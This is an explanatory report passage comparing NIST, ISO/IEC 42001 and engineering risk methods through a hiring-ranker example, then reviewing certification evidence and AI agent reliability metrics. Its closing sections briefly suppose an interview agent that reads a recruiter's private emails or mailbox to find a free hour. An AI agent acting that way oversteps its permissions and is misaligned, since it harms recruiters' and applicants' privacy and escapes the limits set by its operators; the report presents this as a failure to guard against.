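NIST has published a crosswalk that matches the outcomes in its framework to clauses and controls in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The table below applies the crosswalk to one risk, the low scores for people with employment gaps.

| NIST outcome | What the company might do | ISO/IEC 42001 counterpart | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3 | Decide how much work this risk deserves | Risk assessment and treatment | How much work is enough |
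| Map 1.5 | Write down that the ranker may miss at most 10% of any group | General clause on planning for risks | Why 10% |
| Map 5.1 | Estimate the harm at 180 lost chances a month | Risk assessment and impact assessment | Who counts as a good applicant |
| Measure 2.11 | Record omission rates of 60% with a gap and 7% without | Impacts on individuals, groups and society | Which groups to compare, and how |
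| Measure 3.3 | Let rejected applicants appeal to a recruiter | User information and reporting of problems and incidents | How applicants would know they had grounds |
| Manage 2.1 | Compare the ranker with having people read everything | Resources | How much extra cost is reasonable |
| Manage 1.3 | Retrain the model | Risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment | Whether the company could simply have accepted the risk |
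| Manage 1.4 | Record that 27 lost chances a month remain | Impact assessment and technical documentation | Whether 27 is acceptable |

The two frameworks overlap heavily in subject matter, so a company that already follows one can reuse much of its work for the other. Some of the matches in the crosswalk are loose, though. NIST asks organisations to consider alternatives that don't use AI, but the corresponding ISO items concern resources. NIST also wants people to be able to appeal, while the corresponding ISO items concern information and reporting. A company could therefore provide a form for reporting problems, as ISO recommends, without ever reconsidering a decision to reject someone.

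In the crosswalk, NIST matches fairness with ISO's guidance on assessing impacts but not with ISO's control on verification and validation. A company that followed the crosswalk literally could describe how the ranker might affect people with employment gaps without ever measuring how many of them the ranker missed.

Two details in NIST's wording fit the ranker badly. Manage 1.3 allows a company to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. If the hiring company buys insurance against discrimination suits, it transfers its own financial risk, but the applicant still loses her chance at the job. Manage 1.4 requires a company to document the residual risks to "downstream acquirers" and end users. A company acquires the ranker and recruiters use it, so Manage 1.4, read literally, leaves out the applicants. Other outcomes do cover them, including the one on appeals.

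### The employment gaps under engineering methods

In their FMEA, the engineers ranked this failure first and identified the training labels as a possible cause. They then measured its size in tests. After retraining the model, they found through change control that the model missed many more good applicants with foreign degrees than before.

None of these results would follow from the NIST outcomes alone. A company with a careful fairness policy and a diverse committee might never have compared the old version with the new one. Pan and colleagues treat NIST's framework as an organisational guide that can't replace measured results.

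But the engineers never considered whether the company should use a ranker at all, and they didn't give rejected applicants a way to appeal. They assumed the panel's choices were correct, and they picked 10% because they needed some limit.

| | NIST framework | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Engineering methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object controlled | How an organisation handles AI risks, including those of each system | The organisation's decisions about risk | The organisation's management system for AI | One version of a product |
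| Sense of risk | Probability and size of consequences | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Effect of uncertainty, with a separate assessment of impacts on people | Probability and severity of harm |
| Who sets the acceptance level | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | Usually the provider, sometimes a customer or regulator |
| Numbers required | None in particular; some measures can be qualitative | None | No fixed limits | Failure rates, pass marks, sample sizes |
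| Evidence produced | Profiles and documented outcomes | Records of risks and decisions | Audit results, impact assessments, sometimes a certificate | FMEAs, test results, failure logs, version histories |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary; no presumption of conformity with the AI Act | None by themselves, but the AI Act requires some for high-risk systems |
| Harms covered | Wide, including society and the environment | Whatever affects the objectives | Wide in the impact assessment | Mainly those that someone has specified |

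### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Critics object that the organisational frameworks let a company choose its own risk tolerance even when outsiders bear the harm. For example, two companies could use the same ranker, which misses 15% of the panel's choices. If one set its limit at 10% and the other at 20%, only the first would have to fix the ranker, but both would be following NIST's framework.

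The Joint Research Centre found that international AI standards tend to protect organisations' objectives rather than the people the AI Act is meant to protect, which supports part of this objection. The European Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for Article 17 partly because the standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's.

Bisconti and Galisai still recommend that the European standards import or refer to international clauses where possible, because rewriting them creates conflicts for companies that operate globally. This seems reasonable for clauses on keeping documents or training staff, but it would not work for the definition of risk, because everything a company later measures depends on that definition.

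Defenders of the frameworks can reply that nobody could write one limit that suits every use of AI. A written risk tolerance has some value even if the company chose it, because a journalist, a judge or a new manager can later compare it with what the company did.

The best defence of the NIST and ISO frameworks is that the engineering approach has much the same gap, since neither Article 9 of the AI Act nor the draft European standard on risk management sets an acceptable level of risk. The European Commission intends to review harmonised standards for, among other criteria, whether they are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that lets each provider decide what counts as acceptable risk seems unlikely to pass.

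European product law improves on the organisational frameworks because it specifies whose harm counts, but it doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable. For example, a hiring company can't satisfy an inspector by showing that applicants' lost opportunities didn't harm the company.

### Harms that nobody has specified

Critics of the engineering approach worry that engineers can test only for harms somebody has thought to specify. Some harms to society also don't show up in any one company's product.

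Suppose that ten employers buy the same ranker, and a well-qualified woman with an employment gap applies to all ten. If each employer had its own way of screening applications, and each independently had a 60% chance of missing her, the chance that all ten would miss her is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If all ten use the same ranker and it gives her the same low score every time, the chance is 60%. Each employer would measure the same omission rate in both cases, so no single employer's test would reveal the difference. But with the shared ranker she will probably be shut out of the whole occupation, while in the other case she will almost certainly get an interview somewhere.

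The organisational frameworks are better at raising such questions. Under Map 1.1, NIST wants organisations to understand a system's possible effects on communities and society, and ISO/IEC 42001 has guidance on assessing societal impacts. Levene and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own work. They think metrics can capture technical principles, such as robustness, and partly social ones, such as the fairness of an algorithm's results, but they don't claim the same for purely social principles such as accountability.

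Naming a harm doesn't reduce it, however. NIST's Measure 1.1 allows an organisation to document that it will not or cannot measure a risk, so a company could put the shared ranker in that category and do nothing more. An engineer who knew of the problem could go further. The ranker's supplier could count the people whom every one of its customers rejects, compare that number with what independent screening would produce, and set a limit, which would give the harm a specification like any other.

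Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release for harms that people can't yet specify, in which the provider gradually exposes more people to the system and watches for early signs of trouble. This would help with harms that appear quickly but would probably miss slow ones, such as parents taking shorter leave because they have heard that software penalises career gaps.

The objection is therefore right about how harms get onto the list, because engineers depend on other people, including applicants and unions, to tell them what to look for. It is less convincing as a criticism of what engineers do once a harm is on the list.

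### Can a violated right be a residual risk?

Some people reject both approaches when fundamental rights are at stake. They argue that a company may accept some risk to its own profits but should not decide how many violations of other people's rights are acceptable.

The retrained ranker shows why they object. It misses fewer good applicants in total, so someone who adds up lost chances will prefer it. But it misses seven times as many good applicants with foreign degrees as the old version. If most applicants with foreign degrees are immigrants, the company has improved its total partly in a way that harms immigrants. They could fairly complain that nobody asked them and that the gain to people with employment gaps doesn't help them.

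The usual reply is that a complete ban on risk to rights would rule out every method of hiring, because human recruiters discriminate too. The company would have to compare the ranker with them, not with a perfect judge. Article 9 requires providers to judge residual risks acceptable, including risks to fundamental rights, so European legislators evidently didn't think that accepting some risk was incompatible with protecting rights.

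Rights law also allows some weighing. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right can be lawful if it respects the essence of the right and is necessary and proportionate. A judge would ask whether the company had a good reason for the practice and whether a less harmful one would have worked, which is different from multiplying the severity of a harm by its probability. A large benefit to other people wouldn't excuse a harm that the company could easily have avoided.

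This suggests a workable compromise. The company would set a separate limit for each protected group, and no improvement elsewhere could make up for exceeding it. The company would also adopt any less harmful alternative reasonably available, treat only the remaining errors as residual risk, and offer the people affected a way to appeal. Under these rules it could not release either version of the ranker as it stands, because the old one fails people with gaps and the new one fails people with foreign degrees.

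Applying the word "reasonably" still involves an implicit judgement about cost. If the company stopped using the ranker and had people read all 20,000 applications, at five minutes each, this would take about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly eleven full-time recruiters. Most companies, and perhaps most judges, would look for a cheaper option, but someone who thinks rights can't be traded off at all should probably want the company to hire the recruiters, or at least to show that its recruiters would discriminate as much as the ranker does.

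### Who writes the standards?

If standards bodies make some of these choices, it matters who sits on their committees. The European standards for the AI Act come from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the European Commission oversees the committee's work. According to the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, the group said big technology companies prevail on the committee.

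In its reply, the European Commission cited a March 2025 survey of the committee's members, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the group on inclusiveness.

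This is some evidence against the complaint, but outsiders can't check it. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A consultant could be working for a large AI company without the list showing it. A head count is also a poor measure of influence, since a company can pay an employee to attend every meeting for years. The Commission itself reports that the length of the process and the cost of taking part make it hard for public-interest groups to contribute. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, only part of which is on AI.

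Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude companies that make AI systems, and that the committee needs their technical knowledge. That is a fair objection to banning people who work for these companies, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know who employs the committee's members.

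NIST's framework is free to download, while ISO and the national standards bodies sell their standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards, but argues that drafts, minutes and agendas aren't part of the law and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. By that reasoning, the ruling has applied to EN 18286 since the Commission cited it in October.

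Because of this distinction, applicants and their advocates have little information while the important choices are still open. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but only after the committee has written a full draft. Outsiders can also follow the work through ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman.

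European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, which her office announced on 27 November.

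The decision weakens the claim that the Commission approves whatever industry writes. It doesn't settle whether the committee is balanced, and the Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind CEN or CENELEC. The Commission says it can reject a finished standard but can't rewrite the technical content, so much still depends on who helped draft it.

### Fraunhofer's case for assessing both

Schmitz and colleagues, from the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS, argue that assessors should examine both the AI system and the organisation responsible for it. They point out that the European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI had already mixed the two in its advice on fairness. The group wanted a way for people to report discrimination, which only an organisation can provide, and fairness metrics, which have to be calculated for a particular system.

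Each kind of assessment also depends on the other. A test can show that making a credit-scoring model fairer would make it less accurate, but it can't determine which matters more. Schmitz and colleagues want the organisation to settle such conflicts through a stated policy, or through a review board whose members answer for the decision. The organisation also has to provide money and staff, and to keep monitoring the model, because a model that passed its tests may later become unfair. But even a good review board can't judge whether a model is fair unless someone has measured how it treats different groups.

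The engineers would supply the ranker's omission rate for each group. The managers would then decide whether to pay for better labels, stop using the ranker, or have recruiters read more applications, and they would have to give their reasons. Schmitz and colleagues regard a certified management system as the basis for this, but say it isn't enough to show that any AI system is trustworthy.

They present no trial in which companies that assessed both did better than companies that assessed only one. They were also developing methods for assessing AI systems, so they had some stake in the conclusion. Still, the argument doesn't depend much on data, because either assessment could clearly miss a fault that the other would catch.

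In 2022 they judged that the organisational side was further advanced. The product side already had many testing tools, but no agreed way to conclude from a tool's result that a risk was under control. They proposed sorting AI systems into classes of use and writing detailed criteria for each, as IT security specialists do with protection profiles. A class for software that screens job applicants could include a maximum omission rate for people with employment gaps, so the hiring company could no longer choose its own.

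## Do quality systems and certification reduce harm?

The hiring company could follow every procedure described so far without making applicants any better off. Companies in other industries have held certificates for decades, so researchers have been able to count injuries before and after certification. Their results are mixed, and hard to interpret because companies that seek certificates differ from those that don't.

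### Why certified companies look safer

Suppose some companies that use AI to rank job applicants get a certificate and others don't, and researchers measure the share of good applicants each group of companies misses.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified companies | 10% | 7% | −3 points |
| Other companies | 15% | 13% | −2 points |

Afterwards, the certified companies' rate of missing good applicants is six percentage points lower than the others'. It was already five points lower before certification, so certification can account for only about one point. Subtracting one group's change from the other's in this way is called difference-in-differences. Researchers often also match the groups by pairing each certified company with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and record.

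Both methods can still give the wrong answer. If a company's new manager improves the ranker and also applies for a certificate, the improvement will look like an effect of the certificate.

### ISO 9001 and injuries at work

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared employee outcomes at nearly 1,000 matched Californian companies that did or did not adopt ISO 9001. Injury rates declined slightly among the adopters, but their total injury costs did not. Worker injuries are a useful outcome here because ISO 9001 focuses on customers, and a customer-centred system might neglect workers, just as it might neglect rejected applicants.

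The matching took account of earlier injuries, payroll, sales and how dangerous each company's jobs were, and it worked fairly well. In the online appendix, Levine and Toffel compare the two groups in 21 ways, and only one difference reaches the usual 5% threshold, about what chance would produce. That difference is that adopters' injury costs had risen by about 25% shortly before adoption, while the other companies' had fallen slightly. Some of the later decline in injuries could therefore be a return to normal after a temporary rise.

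Another result suggests that matching missed a difference between adopters and other companies. Adopters had about a twentieth of the other companies' risk of going out of business. Levine and Toffel checked credit records and found no sign that adopters had been financially healthier beforehand, but it's hard to believe that a quality system reduces the risk that much. Companies probably apply for a certificate when they have reason to expect to stay in business, and credit records don't capture all of those reasons.

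### Certified safety management

OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced, was a standard for managing health and safety at work, so it should have affected injuries more directly. Two large studies of it had conflicting results.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek safety management certification. After they accounted for this with matching and a difference-in-differences calculation, certification still appeared to reduce injuries and illnesses by 20%.

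*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified Danish workplaces with 12,297 matched ones. The certified workplaces already had 14% fewer severe accidents two years before certification and had 15% fewer three years after it, so the gap barely grew. Dyreborg and colleagues can't tell whether safer workplaces chose to apply or workplaces became safer while preparing for the audit. If preparation explains the early gap, the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

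A customer choosing a supplier hardly needs to know whether certification improved safety or safer companies were more likely to seek it, since certified workplaces were safer in both countries. The difference matters a great deal to a government that makes quality systems compulsory, as the EU has done for high-risk AI. If safer companies were simply more likely to volunteer, requiring the rest to keep the same records may not make them safer.

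The evidence from hospitals has similar problems. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, identifies 15 studies that found better clinical outcomes with accreditation and five that found no effect. None found overall harm. But some of these studies compared hospitals with high and low compliance, and well-run hospitals are probably better at both compliance and medicine.

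Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, comes closer to testing ISO 9001 itself. She compared 97 large American hospitals whose accreditor requires ISO 9001 with 946 that use the Joint Commission, the country's main accreditor. The groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, which is what chance would produce. That measure was the death rate from heart failure, which was 11.7% in the ISO 9001 group and 11.1% in the other. Hospitals therefore have little reason to expect better results from ISO 9001 than from the Joint Commission. The study can't show whether accreditation itself helps, because Kayfes didn't adjust for differences between the hospitals and had no unaccredited group.

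### What happens when the client pays the auditor

A certificate can also fail to reduce harm because the auditor doesn't report accurately. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

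Half the plants chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, 29% of audit reports falsely put a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. Some plants paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that nobody took them. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties because the regulator reserved its harshest ones for large violations.

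The old system required auditors to be recertified every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plant still controlled the auditor's income. A company that seeks an AI certificate has the same control over its certifier's income. The auditors' behaviour clearly depended on who paid them and whether anyone checked their work, though the trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Factory emissions are also easier to recheck than the fairness of a ranking system.

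Surprise government inspections offer another way around the problem. Since 1993, California has required its workplace safety agency to choose some inspections at random, which allowed Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson to compare each inspected company with a similar one that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries and their costs with no detectable harm to the companies' performance, according to the trade magazine ISHN. The researchers took their injury data from workers' compensation claims and other independent sources, according to the news site Capital & Main. This matters because a company may record its injuries more carefully after an inspection.

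### Breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE marking. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. PIP filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use, and about 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

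TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's documents described an acceptable product, but the audits failed to detect that the factory was making a different one. An auditor who compared purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants might have noticed that the quantities didn't match. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act if there were signs of a problem. EU law now requires surprise audits of the makers of such devices at least once every five years.

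Similarly, the hiring company might state in its file that experienced recruiters label its training data, when a manager has bought cheaper labels elsewhere. An auditor would miss this by reading only the procedure, but would probably find it by asking for the invoices.

The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX was itself flawed. One of these aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On each flight, a faulty sensor reading caused new software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. They assumed that pilots would recognise such a malfunction and counter it within seconds, so they rated it as less than catastrophic. This rating made it easier to justify a design that relied on one sensor at a time.

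Boeing also gave the software more control over the tail during development, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know didn't learn of the change. In FMEA terms, the severity score was too low, and nobody independent of Boeing reassessed it when the design changed. The hiring company will be in a similar position when it assesses its own ranker. If its engineers assume recruiters will notice a good applicant with a low rank, they will underestimate the harm, and no outsider has to read their reasoning before release.

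These two cases can't show how often certification fails, because they are famous for how badly they went. They are more useful for showing that an outside check needs to cover the product itself and the assumptions behind its severity ratings.

### The evidence for AI systems

It's too early for AI studies with a follow-up as long as the Danish study's. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023, so even the first certified companies will not have three years of results before 2027. The European quality standard, EN 18286, is only a few months old. NIST's framework is slightly older but harder to study, because companies follow it without a certificate and there is no register of them like the national one Dyreborg and colleagues could use to find certified workplaces.

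Audits of individual AI systems began earlier. TÜV Austria's auditors found faults such as test data that had leaked into training, but finding faults doesn't show whether the audited systems later harmed fewer people. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit procedure that researchers from Volkswagen, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and two universities developed and tried on real systems at two organisations. The auditor maps the system's life cycle, uses a European checklist to decide where the main risks are, then collects documents and runs tests.

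Benbouzid and colleagues acknowledge that the usual audit, which checks a system against its developers' own definition of quality, can't find what the developers overlooked. They therefore let auditors write their own tests, and suggest making developers justify why the system is good enough to use. For the ranker, an auditor might test how it ranks applicants with foreign degrees, even though no limit mentions them. But custom tests make audits harder to compare. Two pilots can show where such a procedure is awkward to follow, but they are far too few to measure its effect on harm.

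### What it costs, and who pays

Estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act differ by more than a factor of ten, largely because they cover different things. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports that the European Commission expects compliance to add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system of certain high-risk kinds. That figure is for systems already subject to product-safety and quality rules, and others would cost more. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine article critical of the Act, estimates that a firm of 50 people making AI for a regulated industry would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at the start, plus up to €150,000 a year.

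Estimates of the Act's cost differ partly because of the quality system. Setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Ben Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, included this cost in his estimate. Commission staff left it out of theirs because most companies that make AI already have such systems, and said that counting it would be "misleading".

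They may be right about large companies. But the study supporting the Commission's own impact assessment found that small and medium-sized firms were less likely to have a quality system already. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, quotes this finding against the Commission. The study warned that the one-off expense could deter new firms from developing high-risk AI, with less effect on established ones. For example, if a quality system costs €300,000, a supplier with 200 customers for its ranker must recover €1,500 from each, while a newcomer with two customers must recover €150,000 from each.

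The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an earlier estimate that costs across the EU will be at most €100 million to €500 million a year for providers of high-risk systems, plus about €100 million for verification. This assumes that harmonised standards exist, but most still don't. The Commission expects costs to be 34% higher without them, based on a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge to prepare for the Act. Of these companies, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure, and the Commission's average seems to count them as expecting no increase. Excluding them would raise the average to about 57%.

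Providers pay these costs first and pass on what they can to the employers who buy from them. The Act lets firms with fewer than ten employees meet parts of the quality system requirement in a simplified way. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this to all small and medium-sized firms, which it thought would help about 7,000 more companies. Small firms can also save money by building on an existing ISO 9001 system or by sharing a recruiters' panel with other firms. Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) broadly welcomed the Act but complained of redundant documentation and high costs.

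Whether €300,000 is too much depends on what the quality system achieves. Suppose it leads the hiring company to find and fix the employment-gap problem a year earlier than it otherwise would. Then 1,836 more people get a chance at a job, at about €160 each, plus the cost of retraining the model. If the system has only a one-in-ten chance of leading to this discovery, the expected cost per person rises to about €1,600.

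### Does paperwork displace safety work?

Critics think quality systems can increase harm. Suppose the ranker's engineers have 80 hours a month for safety, and testing how it treats one more group of applicants takes 20 hours. If the quality system's new records take 60 of those hours, the engineers can test only one group instead of four, and they may not choose people with foreign degrees. The records also reassure managers, who may then ask fewer questions.

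If this happened on a large scale, accidents would probably rise after certification, but none of the studies above found that. Injuries fell in the American workplaces, fell slightly in the Californian companies, and stayed about the same in the Danish ones. These are averages, so paperwork could still have made some workplaces more dangerous while others improved. But the results are fairly good evidence against the claim that certification usually makes safety worse.

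Defenders also cite aviation, which has become much safer since the 1970s under rules that require a great deal of documentation. The trend doesn't show how much the documentation contributed, because engines, flight simulators and accident investigation all improved over the same period.

What the paperwork leads to probably matters more. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches, particularly when nobody at the workplace has to decide to use them. A guard built into a saw protects a tired worker who would have forgotten a rule. Likewise, the hiring company's written rule about testing supplier updates failed within three months, and the company then had its software enforce the rule. The paperwork was still useful, because an audit of it exposed the failure.

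### A trial for AI quality systems

Researchers could settle much of this for hiring software with a randomised trial. They would recruit companies that all want certification for their software that ranks applicants, then randomly choose which get it now and which wait two years. This addresses selection bias, because both groups wanted certification.

An independent laboratory could measure the outcome by giving every ranker the same unseen applications, from which a panel of recruiters has already picked the best. It would record how many of the panel's choices each ranker missed, overall and in groups that the companies don't know in advance. The outcome shouldn't be the number of incidents each company reports. In the bookkeeper's case, good procedures led the hiring company to record 3,600 failures after one complaint, so it would have looked far worse than a company that ignored it.

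The number of companies needed depends on how much they differ. If their omission rates have a standard deviation σ of 5 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of δ = 2 points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 25 / 4 = 98 companies

Testing every ranker before the trial too would reduce the number of companies needed. If companies' first and later results have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first results would cut the number by about half, to 50 in each group. A trial of that size would be expensive but feasible. It would reveal little about medical AI or credit scoring, which would need their own trials.

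The researchers could also use the Gujarat design. Half the certified companies would choose and pay their own auditors as usual, and the researchers would assign auditors to the other half, pay them from a common fund and check them at random. If only the second group's rankers improved, the problem would be the market for audits rather than quality systems themselves.

In Europe, researchers can make the first comparison only before 2 December 2027. From that date, the AI Act will require every provider of a new hiring system in the EU to have a quality system, so researchers will no longer be able to assign some providers to wait. They could still randomise which providers use an outside auditor, because the Act leaves that choice to the providers.

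## Do these methods work for AI agents and frontier models?

The ranker only scores applications, whereas an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and can use tools such as email and databases. Suppose the hiring company adds an agent that arranges interviews by reading applications, checking recruiters' calendars, writing to applicants and updating their records. The agent may handle the same request differently on different days, and nobody can unsend a rejection that it emails by mistake.

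Many agents run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some people fear that these models could contribute to catastrophes of a kind that has never happened, which would leave engineers with no past failures to count.

### Four dimensions of an agent's reliability

An average success rate leaves out much of what a company needs to know about an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a Princeton group, examines how aviation, nuclear power and other industries treat reliability and identifies four dimensions of reliability for agents.

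| Dimension | What testers do | A failure by the interview agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat a task under the same conditions | It books an interview on one attempt but not on the next |
| Robustness | Reword the instructions, change data formats or make tools fail | It can "arrange an interview" but not "set up a meeting" |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is, then compare this with the results | It reports 95% confidence in bookings that are right half the time |
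| Safety | Record how often it breaks a rule and how serious each violation is | It sends one applicant's medical details to another |

The group measures these with twelve formulas. The one for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks, p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a particular task, and the sum covers all the tasks. A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Constant failure counts as consistent because the company can find out which tasks the agent fails at and give them to a person.

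The three agents below all succeed 90% of the time on average.

| Success rate by task | Chance of five successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 59% | 0.64 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 66% | 0.68 |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 1 |

The first chance is 0.9⁵ and the second is (1 + 0.8⁵)/2. The hiring company should prefer the third agent, although a test that ran each task once would probably show no difference between the agents.

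The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeded or failed at random, like a coin toss, should score 0, but over five runs per task it would average about 0.2, because five tosses never split evenly. Erratic agents therefore look somewhat better than they are.

Safety is

S = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

where the last term is the average severity of the violations. An AI judge rates each violation as low, medium or high, and these ratings count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the interview agent breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks, its score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks also scores 0.99.

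The formula thus treats four emails sent outside office hours as no better than one leak of medical details, and Krisper's objection to doing arithmetic with ordinal scores applies here too. Rabanser and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping safety out of their overall score, so good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. Pan and colleagues use the same product of probability and severity, and warn that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. An average gives little information about those few. The scale also stops at 1, so leaking one applicant's details and deleting all 20,000 applications could get the same score.

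### What two years of better models changed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, agents handle customer service for a simulated airline, where they change bookings and issue refunds. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted each task five times. The group also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

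Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, and more slowly than accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Agents that could do a task often failed it on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed.

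Calibration improved noticeably, meaning that agents' stated confidence now matches their success rates more closely. But even if an agent is perfectly calibrated, because it reports 80% confidence in every booking and gets 80% of them right, a recruiter can't tell from its reports which bookings to check. For that she needs discrimination, which means the agent reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones.

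The newest models also broke fewer rules. The commonest violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 tasks is a small sample. The group tried only one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark and relied on an AI judge to find violations. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested. On the other hand, the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. Some of the measured unreliability also came from faults in the tests. When the group dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, because an agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

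Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement because current models are far from perfect, though they accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent. This is their reply to the possible objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. The formula for outcome consistency shows that measuring it becomes less useful as accuracy approaches 100%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can have a consistency anywhere from 0.64 to 1, so it's well worth measuring. At 99%, the consistency must be at least 0.96, so measuring it adds little information.

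The objection is weaker for robustness and safety. An agent that books every interview correctly in a test could still fail when a recruiter words a request differently, or read private emails to find a free hour. The reliability an agent needs also depends on who checks its work. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks may be a useful assistant if a recruiter approves each email, but most companies wouldn't want it to send emails on its own.

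### Four levels of failure

When an agent fails, engineers need to know what to repair. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, shown in the table below for the interview agent.

| Level | Example | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model misreads a date on a CV | Check the date against the original file |
| 2. Operational loop | The calendar returns an error, so the agent tries again 400 times and sends 400 invitations | Stop after three attempts |
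| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent opens a recruiter's private mailbox to find a free hour | Give it no access to mailboxes |
| 4. Network and governance | A second agent that should catch mistakes makes the same ones, and nobody is responsible for the pair | Use an independent check and name an owner |

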